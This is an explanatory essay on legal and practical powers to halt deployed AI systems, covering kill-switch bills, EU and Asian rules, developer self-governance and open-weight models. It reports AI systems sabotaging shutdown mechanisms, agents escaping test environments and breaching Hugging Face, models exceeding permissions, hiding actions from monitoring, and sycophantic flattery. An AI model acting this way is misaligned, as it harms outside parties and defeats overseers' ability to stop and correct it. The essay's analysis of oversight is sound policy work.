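# Who should have the power to reverse AI deployment, and what should trigger it

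## What reversing an AI deployment means and who can order it today

Deployment is the point at which an artificial intelligence (AI) system goes into real use, such as when a chatbot opens to the public, a company starts renting out a model over the internet, or a hospital starts using a program to sort its scans. Much of the debate about AI safety concerns what should happen before that point, especially how developers should test a model and whether they should release it. But if something goes wrong or looks likely to after people have come to rely on a system, somebody has to decide whether it keeps running. For most AI systems, the law does not settle who makes that decision.

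Reversal means restricting, suspending, withdrawing or recalling an AI system already in use. Reversal authority is the recognised power to order or carry out a reversal. The main candidates to hold this authority are developers, national governments, international bodies and the public.

### Degrees of reversal

The mildest form of reversal is throttling, where the operator slows a system down or caps how much anyone can use it. Restriction goes further by removing a feature, such as the ability to run code, or shutting out a class of users. Suspension stops all use for a time, but the system stays intact and is expected to return. Withdrawal from a market ends supply there, though copies customers have already installed may keep working. Recall is meant to reach those copies too. The European Union's AI Act defines it as returning a system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling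 its use.

Someone with the power to reverse a deployment may order one degree of reversal and get another. According to the legal scholar Oren Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026), the US government told the developer Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, but the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

Only a deployed AI system can be reversed, so pausing a model's training or holding back its release does not count. In August 2026 OpenAI paused internal work on its unreleased model Astra wherever that work fell short of stricter security controls, and moved the model into isolated test environments. Customers lost nothing because none had the model yet. Halting a deployed system takes away something that people may have built a business or a hospital routine around. It is also harder than halting work on an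 unreleased model, which is still with its developer, because a deployed system may be running inside thousands of other organisations.

The definition awkwardly excludes systems that cause harm outside the laboratory while still being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under internal test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Ending that test would not count as a reversal, because the agents had not been deployed. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced that month, has a similar exclusion. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that companies offer to third parties and leaves out incidents during structured testing.

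### Five questions about any power to halt

Perez asks four questions about every stopping mechanism, from the red button on an escalator to a government shutdown order: what can technically be halted, who may halt it, what evidence justifies halting it, and whose knowledge counts.

Stopping an escalator is technically simple and usually safe. Stopping a chemical plant is harder because the running process keeps heat and pressure in check. An abrupt halt can cause the release that operators wanted to avoid, so they must shut the plant down in a set order. AI agents, which act through software tools instead of only producing text, are harder still to stop. Perez counts at least six places where someone could intervene: the model, its connections to tools and services, the server that runs the agent's controlling program, the servers that run the model, the processors underneath, and the power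 supply. Intervening at any one of them stops the agent only partially. If the model is stopped, instructions it has already issued may still go through. If the operator cuts off one tool, the program may try another. Cutting the power may destroy the logs that would explain what happened, and none of these interventions can recall a sent email or reverse a payment.

A capable agent might also resist being halted. Perez reports experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. Those scenarios were contrived, and the figure for resisting shutdown was roughly 16% in a benchmark of realistic, benign ones. Nobody has a good estimate of how common resistance is in ordinary use.

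Authority is simple when anyone may press the stop button. On a railway, a passenger can raise the alarm, but drivers and controllers have to coordinate the stop with the other trains on the line. With an AI agent, the developer of the model, the company that deploys it and the operator of the servers can each stop only part of it. The legal authority to order a halt and the technical ability to carry it out may also belong to different organizations. A regulator may have the right to order a halt without access to any of the systems involved, and the cloud company that can shut down the servers has no mandate to judge whether the AI is dangerous.

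A trigger is the evidence that permits or requires a reversal. It can be fixed in advance, as in chemical plants, where engineers set a pressure threshold and the valves close when the pressure crosses it. The alternative is to let whoever holds the power to reverse decide at the time whether the evidence is good enough. Someone who sees a person caught in an escalator needs neither a threshold nor much judgment to stop it. Evidence about an AI system is rarely that clear, and in a bad case the system may have tampered with it.

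So it matters whose account the decision-maker has to listen to. A bank or hospital that runs another company's model will often notice failures before the developer does, but it cannot inspect the model. Perez contrasts this with an airline, which does not build its aircraft but has its own engineers and flight data and can argue with the manufacturer. Under the EU rules, a hospital that knows of a risk must suspend its own use of the model and report the risk, but it has no say in whether the same model keeps running everywhere else.

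A fifth question is when the system may run again. Perez treats restart more as a gap in the law than as a separate question, but a power to halt is incomplete without an answer to it. None of the AI laws and codes he examined states who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. Without a restart condition, meaning what someone must show before a halted system may run again, the system can return with its fault unfixed or stay off long after the reason for halting it has gone. A sunset clause, under which a permission or power lapses on a set date unless somebody renews it, would at least supply a default, because a halting order would expire unless its holder made the case for it again.

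### Two ways to get it wrong

In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and the steps caught his clothing. Riders passed him and a marked stop button for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The opposite failure is when someone presses the button as a joke and the sudden stop makes riders fall.

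The AI counterparts are missed reversal, which means failing to halt a system that should have been halted, and wrongful reversal, which means halting one that should have been left running. An employer commits a missed reversal if it learns that its screening software is rejecting qualified applicants and leaves the software on. A regulator commits a wrongful reversal if it misreads a test result and shuts down a sound model that hospitals depend on. Wrongful reversal can also be deliberate, as when someone uses a safety power to punish a company or help its rival.

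Guarding against needless stops tends to cause missed ones, and vice versa. Washington's transit authority once avoided advertising its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled them. Boston's authority ran a publicity campaign after the 2026 death. Perez notes that when the same escalator trapped a second person that July, it was stopped within about two minutes.

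The available data on AI cover harm from systems left running much better than they cover needless shutdowns. Perez found no halt of any kind in about 80% of 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm, but a database of harms is unlikely to include systems that somebody switched off needlessly. Lawmakers have also given little thought to needless shutdowns. Of the American proposals Perez reviews, only two require anyone to weigh the damage a shutdown could do to critical infrastructure: the Kill Switch bill and California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

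### What forty instruments provide

Perez collected forty instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI systems or services. They include international codes, technical standards, companies' own safety frameworks, and statutes and regulations from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. He looked for three kinds of binding provision: a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, and a requirement to build in the capacity to halt. He excluded measures that cut off a single user but leave the system running for everyone else.

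Seven instruments passed. Only the first three in the table reach a system in operation.

| Instrument | Who may or must act | What the halt reaches |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | The person overseeing the system, the organisation using it, its provider; public authorities for market measures | The system in operation; its presence on the market |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency, by a request that the recipient must obey unless it has good cause | The system in operation |
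| Vietnam, Law on AI (2025) | Developers and providers after a serious incident; the competent state agency | The system in operation; its presence on the market |
| South Korea, Framework Act on AI (2026) | The science minister, after an investigation finds a breach | The operator's provision of the system |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | The provider; regulators | A flow of illegal content; the service |
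| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | The provider, on a major security threat; regulators | The service |
| California AI Transparency Act (2024) | The provider, by revoking a licence | One licensee's use |

Even these three have gaps. The EU Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure, but Perez points out that public authorities may not press it and must instead use market measures such as recall. South Korea's agency heads can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, but the minister can only recommend that companies adopt the capability to shut down. Vietnam comes closest to assigning every role, since it places duties on companies and gives the state a separate power. Under most of the remaining triggers, either the regulated company judges whether it has crossed the threshold or a regulator must first establish a breach.

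Thirteen of the forty are American state statutes on companion chatbots, which all address the same problem and contain no duty to halt anything. Counting them once changes the result from seven in forty to seven in twenty-eight. Perez also left out laws on older activities that AI has since entered. The count therefore excludes Texas's power to suspend or restrict an automated vehicle that is not in safe operating condition, and the export-control power behind the June 2026 order. A government that wants to halt an AI system may well find a legal way to do it, but probably under a law written for another purpose, with a trigger that has little to do with how AI fails.

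No AI-specific US statute lets anyone order a running system to stop. The Kill Switch bill would let the Department of Homeland Security do so for the most expensive models after a defined incident, but Broadband Breakfast reported in late November 2026 that it was still in committee. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that the current enthusiasm for kill switches leaves open who would use one, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

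Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are frontier developers, companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Each has published a framework with conditions under which it would delay development or withhold a release, but Perez found nothing in any of the three about halting a model already running. A developer that serves a model from computers it controls can still cut off access within hours, so it has the most practical power to reverse a deployment today, whatever the statutes provide.

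### Open-weight models

That practical power disappears with an open-weight model, one whose parameters (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves) the developer has published. Anyone can download the file and run it on their own machines, without going through the developer's servers. After publication, nobody controls every copy. The developer can take down its own copy and revoke the licence, and a hosting site can delete the file, but the copies people already have will still work, and nobody keeps a full list of who has them. A government could forbid use and seize the machines it finds, which would halt particular deployments but not recall the model. Perez found no instrument addressed to the hubs that distribute models, and none in force that covers the servers, processors or power supply, through which an outsider might still be able to stop a private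 copy. Researchers have proposed processors that stop working unless someone periodically renews their authorisation, but no law requires them. Open-weight models also make it less effective to withdraw a commercial model, because a program that loses access to the commercial model can switch to an open one.

### The link to gradual disempowerment

The powers described so far apply to one system or model at a time, so they could all fail to prevent the danger described in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025). Economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, govern and take part. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI systems gradually take over those roles, people could lose their influence over these institutions without any system breaking out or seizing power, and the loss could become permanent.

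Each step might remain reversible on its own. A firm could dismiss its AI managers, and a ministry could go back to human caseworkers. But a firm that does so alone may fall behind its competitors, and after some years the ministry may no longer employ anyone who knows the work. People could then control each system separately and still be unable to change course together. Existing triggers would help little, since most are tied to imminent harm, a serious incident or a breach of the rules, and a slow transfer of influence may involve none of these. This argument is based on incentives rather than a measured trend, and it depends on whether going back alone gets harder with time. If it does, whoever holds the power to reverse deployments would need authority over many of them at once, and would have to act before any one had visibly failed.

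## The case for leaving the decision with developers

A frontier developer already has most of what it needs to reverse a deployment. It controls the servers, keeps the logs of what the model did and employs the people who trained it. Anyone else who wanted to halt the model would have to get the evidence from the developer, interpret it and ask the developer to act. If harm is spreading quickly, those steps may take too long.

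### What developers can see and do

OpenAI's monitoring of its own research illustrates the evidence involved. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning, tool use and full sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so a halt should come about an hour after the first suspicion. A government agency could match this only with the same live access and its own experts on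 call.

OpenAI wrote that procedure for training, testing and tool use of its then unreleased model Astra. Developers can also act quickly on a commercial product. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, the company had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios report that Perez cites.

A developer can also halt part of a system and leave the rest running. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, one of the two models in the June case, with classifiers (programs that sort requests) that sent questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Perez reports that to get Fable 5 back into service, Anthropic trained another classifier to block the specific evasion method that had worried the government. An outsider who does not know how the model and its safeguards fit together is more likely to order the whole system shut down.

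Small companies would suffer most from a blunt shutdown. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Darren Guccione of the security company Keeper Security says they are likely to depend on the same frontier models, while large companies can afford a wider range. Customers are also poorly equipped to shut AI systems down themselves. In a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, 79% reported having no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security software and so has an interest in finding such a gap, but even if the true figure were much lower, the developer would still be the only party able to act for many users.

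### The AI Emergency Button Act

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants to write this division of labour into law. His AI Emergency Button Act would require any company that sells an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch, and the company would decide when to use it, according to his description in Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). "Don't put the federal government or any government in charge of the kill switch," he said in FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026).

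According to NDTV Profit, Kennedy has compared the requirement to the safety shutoffs on heavy machinery and jet skis. But a jet ski's shutoff is usually a cord clipped to the rider, which stops the engine automatically when the rider falls off. Kennedy's proposal requires a shutoff but nothing that would trigger it automatically. Frontier developers can already cut off the models they serve, so the bill would change little for them unless it also set a trigger or made them prove that the mechanism worked. It could matter more for a developer that has never planned for a shutdown. For open-weight models, it is hard to see what the developer could install.

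On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He said Congress should understand the technology better first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. That is a fair complaint about a broad mandate, though careful drafting could address it. The AI Kill Switch Act, for instance, covers only systems whose training required more than $100 million in computing, according to Broadband Breakfast. Paul instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused, saying another study could mean more delay.

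Paul's objection closed only the fast route, and the Senate did not vote on the bill itself, although some coverage has described it as rejected. Senators already did not expect it or the rival AI bills to move, Stanciuc (2026) reported the day before in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September. No further action on Kennedy's bill has been reported since the objection, and it will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Kennedy would then have to reintroduce it in a Senate with a 56–44 Democratic majority, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

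### What OpenAI did when it had to decide

OpenAI has halted or held back its own models often enough since 2025 to test the case for leaving the decision with developers. As far as is publicly known, no one ordered the company to make any of the following decisions.

The clearest reversal came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, less than a week after releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the update finished rolling out on Friday 25 April and the company had recognised the problem by Sunday. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

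The rollback was fast, but some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company went ahead because its quantitative tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Public complaints then helped to show what the tests had missed. The release was also easy to reverse, because the older version was ready and ChatGPT never went offline.

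In a July 2026 post, OpenAI disclosed that it had suspended internal access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, the same model that had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. During limited use by staff, the model had behaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed. In some incidents, each step looked acceptable but the sequence led to a result that nobody would have approved. OpenAI warned that such a model can learn what an approval system misses and use that to get around it. In one incident that OpenAI rated as low severity, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine if the command had not timed out. In another, it tried without a good reason to get into other employees' machines.

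OpenAI built new tests from what it had seen, redesigned its safeguards to follow whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The episode is good evidence for leaving the decision with developers, since nobody outside the company could have noticed the problem. But it is unclear how long the model was off, and outsiders learned of the suspension only after it had ended.

The breach of Hugging Face that same month is much worse for the claim that developers see the evidence first. Perez notes that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI then halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, and let the work resume case by case. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model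 learns from rewards) on the latest models it meant to release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold. On 7 August it had also concluded that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyber capabilities in its safety framework, which gave it another reason for caution.

The August measures were a training pause, so no customer lost a product, but OpenAI did bear costs. Experts told Fortune (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026) that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring would continue to use roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

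In the same announcement, OpenAI admitted something that weakens the case for developers: until then, its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. The company had the records but was not examining all of them as they came in. It has since reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some of those organisations may have known already. Still, judging by the number, a developer seems able to hold the evidence for some time before anyone there notices it.

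OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping. This was mainly a training pause, but halting internal use also reversed a deployment to the extent that staff relied on the models for their work.

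Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped their isolated machines, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found unauthorized ways to communicate with each other. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and decided to train its frontier models without internet access from then on. It thus set itself a restart condition and tested it, which is more than the laws in the previous section require. But it did not announce the restart until 23 October, three weeks after it happened. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company has not described what improvements would justify loosening the new restriction.

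Finally, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had dropped its plan for an October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). It is not publicly known how long OpenAI took to decide.

### The company as judge in its own case

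These decisions show that a developer will sometimes stop, even when stopping brings delay and expense. They are weaker evidence about the situation that worries critics most, in which a company would have to withdraw a product that earns a lot of money, with no older version to replace it, while competitors keep selling theirs. OpenAI faced nothing like that in any of the five cases. Unlike a training pause, which causes delay but doesn't drive customers away, a withdrawal sends them to a rival, and some may not come back.

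Needless halts and missed ones also harm different people. OpenAI and its customers would bear most of the harm from a needless halt, but much of the harm from a missed one may fall on people who never chose to use the model, as it did on Hugging Face. Bad publicity makes a missed halt hurt the developer a little more, and it probably hastened the GPT-4o rollback, but it works best on faults that users can see and complain about.

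The company also writes the rules by which it judges itself. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework, just after finding that Astra might have reached the framework's Critical level. OpenAI had a respectable reason for the revision, since models had become dangerous while still in testing and the company said it needed safeguards beyond those in the framework. But an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the revision was necessary or just convenient. Six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its own pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

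The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, which is promoting a ban on artificial superintelligence, cites earlier promises of this kind and argues that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to honour them. That claim is too strong, because OpenAI's two training pauses were costly, but it is closer to the truth about products already on sale.

### Outside evaluators, pacing and boards

Those who want developers to keep this decision can propose changing the conditions under which companies make it, so they do not have to claim that companies are impartial.

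Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known proposal of this sort in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He called for embedded evaluators (independent assessors who work inside a company) and for cooperation between countries. He also wanted developers to coordinate how fast they advance, with shared checkpoints for new capabilities. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Perez records that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to adopt embedded evaluators too.

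Embedded evaluators would deal with part of the objection, because a company would find it harder to ignore or play down a warning that an independent expert had also seen. A review of OpenAI by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, gives a rough idea of what they could contribute. In a pilot earlier in 2026, the reviewers found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems that OpenAI had missed, including one that agents could have exploited to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI later told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but on 22 October, three weeks after training had restarted, the two groups said that they had not verified this. An evaluator in that position can inform the decision, and perhaps embarrass the company afterwards, but cannot hold up a restart.

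The access is also voluntary, so a company could withdraw it when relations worsen, which is likely to be when access matters most. Perez wants the law to guarantee independent evaluators access to the evidence that a halt depends on.

Coordinated pacing is meant to ease competitive pressure by having every leading developer slow down together, so that none falls behind by being careful. More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a statement in July 2026 calling for an international capacity to pace the development of automated AI. But as Perez says, these proposals address how fast new capabilities arrive, not how to stop a system already in operation. A company that withdrew a faulty model would still lose customers to a rival whose model was running normally, even if both had agreed to delay their next releases. To remove that pressure, developers would have to agree in advance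 to withdraw models with the same fault together, or not to poach each other's customers during a halt. Such agreements could conflict with antitrust law.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence concentrates instead on how each company governs itself. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026) that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

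A board committee's one advantage over an outside evaluator is that it can have real power over the company's managers. Whether it uses that power depends on who sits on it and what it may order. When OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in 2024, ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI"* reported that Altman, the chief executive, would help lead it, so he would have been advising the board on his own decisions. He left that September. OpenAI then made Zico Kolter, a computer scientist on its board, the chair and said that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This was a clear improvement, but it is easier to delay a release than to withdraw a model that already has customers, and directors normally owe duties to the company whose revenue a withdrawal would cut.

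### Liability

Liability would leave the decision with the developer but make it pay for any harm its model did after it learned of a danger, so leaving the model on would no longer be the cheap option. A court would judge the evidence later, so no official would have to judge it as events unfolded. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for AI liability rules, but that in the same plan it also asks for mandatory incident reporting and a government power to halt models that pose a catastrophic risk, so it evidently does not expect liability to be enough.

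There are good reasons for that doubt. A claimant would have to prove what the model did and what the company knew, and most of the evidence would be in the company's own logs. Courts can take years. In the worst cases, the damage could exceed everything the company owns, and liability beyond that amount adds no deterrence. Liability could also give the developer a reason to make the wrong decision. A developer that is liable for harm from models it leaves running, but not for the disruption when it switches one off, has a reason to halt too readily. If customers could sue over every interruption, it would have a reason to wait too long. The rules would have to make the company liable for both mistakes.

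### Measure 4.2 of the EU Code of Practice

European rules already tie a company to its own conclusions in one respect. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for the European Commission in 2025, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Measure 4.2, in the safety and security chapter, applies to the most capable models and covers their development, use and sale.

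Under Measure 4.1, each signatory first sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, with measurable risk levels and a margin for error, and then assesses its model against them. If the risk is unacceptable, or looks likely to become so soon, Measure 4.2 requires the signatory to reduce it before proceeding, if necessary by withholding the model, restricting its availability, withdrawing it or recalling it. The signatory must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and may proceed only once it finds the risk acceptable. This is close to a restart condition, although the company itself again judges whether the condition is met.

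Unlike Kennedy's bill, which would require a switch but leave its use optional, Measure 4.2 requires companies to act but doesn't prescribe a switch. The duty applies only when a company itself concludes that a model's risks are unacceptable, so a developer that sets generous criteria, or avoids looking too closely, may never trigger it. Signatories must document their criteria and reasoning for the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, so they can't do this entirely in private. If a company recorded that a model's risks were unacceptable and then left it on the market, the regulator could rely on the company's own documents, but it would find it much harder to prove that a favourable assessment was wrong.

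## The case for national governments

Embedded evaluators, board committees and voluntary accords all leave a company free to ignore advice to withdraw a model. A government can order the company to withdraw it, fine the company if it disobeys, send inspectors to check that the model is off, and ask a court to enforce the order.

A government also has reason to protect people who never dealt with the company. A business can cancel its subscription if it dislikes how a model behaves, but that doesn't help an organisation whose network somebody else's agents have broken into. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. A power to halt deployment would let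 the government step in while the damage was still going on, rather than sue afterwards.

Government officials have to answer for how they use shutdown powers. A company can go to court if they halt a sound model, and voters can remove the politicians responsible if they ignore a dangerous one. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 midterms in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. That is weak evidence of support for shutdown powers, since people may object to a data centre for reasons unrelated to dangerous models. Elections are also too rare to correct a particular mistake, and people harmed in other countries have no vote.

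### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The bill would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks.

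The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), as posted on Lieu's website, covers AI technology if developing the system took computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such technology, offer it to third parties through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

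The revenue test may not cover new models at first. If "such technology" means the particular model, a model released in 2026 would be exempt until 2027 at the earliest, because it earned nothing in 2025. If the phrase means all of a company's expensive models together, the largest developers would be covered immediately. CISA could settle the meaning, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards.

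A covered company would have to keep the ability to stop the model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. When writing these rules, CISA would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as milder steps such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

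The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a covered incident had occurred. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their agreement. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy. The company would then have to preserve the model's parameters and operating records, warn the people affected where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would check compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic review.

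A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Ordinary administrative law allows that court to suspend an order while it hears the case, though the bill does not mention this. The bill also has no rule on when an order ends or what the company must show before restarting the model.

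Breaking the general rules could bring fines of up to $2 million a day, and breaking the rules on emergency orders up to $20 million a day. The larger fine would ruin a company that only just met the $500 million revenue test. But a company earning more than about $7.3 billion a year from its models would take in more each day than it paid in fines. For a company of that size, the more serious threat is that the Attorney General could ask a federal court to enforce the order.

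A legal duty to build a switch might also create a target for attackers. Someone who stole the right credentials, or forged an order from Homeland Security, could cut off every hospital and bank that used the model. The bill reduces this danger by leaving the switch with the company. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the department would get no direct access to developers' servers, and the government would control no universal switch. Developers' existing shutoffs are already targets. Forged orders remain a risk, and a hostile state might try to provoke a covered incident so that the government would shut down an American model. The bill does not require a secure channel for sending orders, or tests of whether the switch can withstand intruders, although CISA could perhaps add both.

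In early December 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. PolicyRisk, a legislative tracker, lists no recorded votes and at least eleven cosponsors by 5 October, including the Republicans Moran and Anna Paulina Luna. Lieu told Bloomberg Government in November that Congress could pass the bill before the session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast. Otherwise it will lapse on 3 January 2027. Its prospects may be better in the next House, where Democrats will hold a majority, Lieu will have their fourth-ranking post, and Moran co-chairs a new cross-party caucus on AI safety. It would still need President Trump's signature, and the Democratic majorities in both chambers fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

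### The Hugging Face breach under the bill

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the bill might not cover that breach.

The first difficulty is that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI said the breach occurred during an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced exploitation, so it could argue that the whole event was part of a test. The department's best answer would be that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that agents inside another company's live systems had left that environment. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, so a court could rule either way.

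The second difficulty is that one of the models was unreleased. OpenAI attributed the breach to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. An unreleased model can meet the $100 million test, which depends only on the cost of computing. But the bill defines a covered company as one that makes "such technology" available to others. OpenAI's commercial products would probably make it a covered company, but it is unclear whether the shutdown duties would extend to models that only its staff could use.

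If the breach got past both obstacles, it would still have to match one of four kinds of incident.

| Kind of covered incident | Application to the breach |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down | Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew it was responsible, so there was probably no such instruction |
| Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | Nobody died, and losses on that scale seem unlikely |
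| Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | It depends on whether the agents hid their activity or OpenAI simply failed to notice it |
| Loss of control, including pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator did not intend | The best fit, if OpenAI meant the agents to attack only test targets |

Even the best fit is open to dispute. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, writes in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that by most accounts the system did what it was directed to do. On that view, the agents pursued the goal OpenAI gave them, but in the wrong place. The department could reply that OpenAI never intended an attack on a real company.

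A few changes to the text would remove much of this doubt. For instance, Congress could specify that the testing exclusion ends once a system affects anyone outside the test, and that a covered company's unreleased models count. Deleting the exclusion altogether would be a mistake, because a model resisting shutdown in a laboratory would then be a covered incident, and a developer might prefer not to run the test. Congress would probably have to amend the incident definition itself, because the text on Lieu's website lets CISA revise only the definitions of companies and technology. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports instead that CISA would decide which incidents the bill covers.

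That definition may be too wide outside testing. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement of the bill, describes a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but the concealment provision doesn't require any harm. A coding agent that hid a minor error from its monitoring software would seem to qualify, and the proportionality requirement would then be the only safeguard against a severe order.

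An emergency order also probably wouldn't have changed much in July. Hugging Face had already ended the intrusion, and OpenAI halted its riskiest research runs itself. OpenAI told the public within about a day of tracing the attack, much sooner than the bill would have required it to tell the government. The power would have mattered if OpenAI had refused to stop.

### What officials would know

Thierer considers it "very unlikely" that the government could immediately use such a law to stop a cyber intrusion. His doubt is reasonable, because an official who learns of an attack from a report filed 15 days later cannot stop it, and one who acts sooner may have to rely on the developer's account of what the model is doing.

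However, a government can see some things that a developer cannot. CISA already works with organisations that suffer cyberattacks, so it could connect reports from several of them before a developer recognised its own agents. OpenAI was slow to recognise its agents in July. H.R. 9917 would also let the government demand documents and testimony. Recognising that an attack is under way and ordering the agents switched off takes less knowledge than explaining why they attacked.

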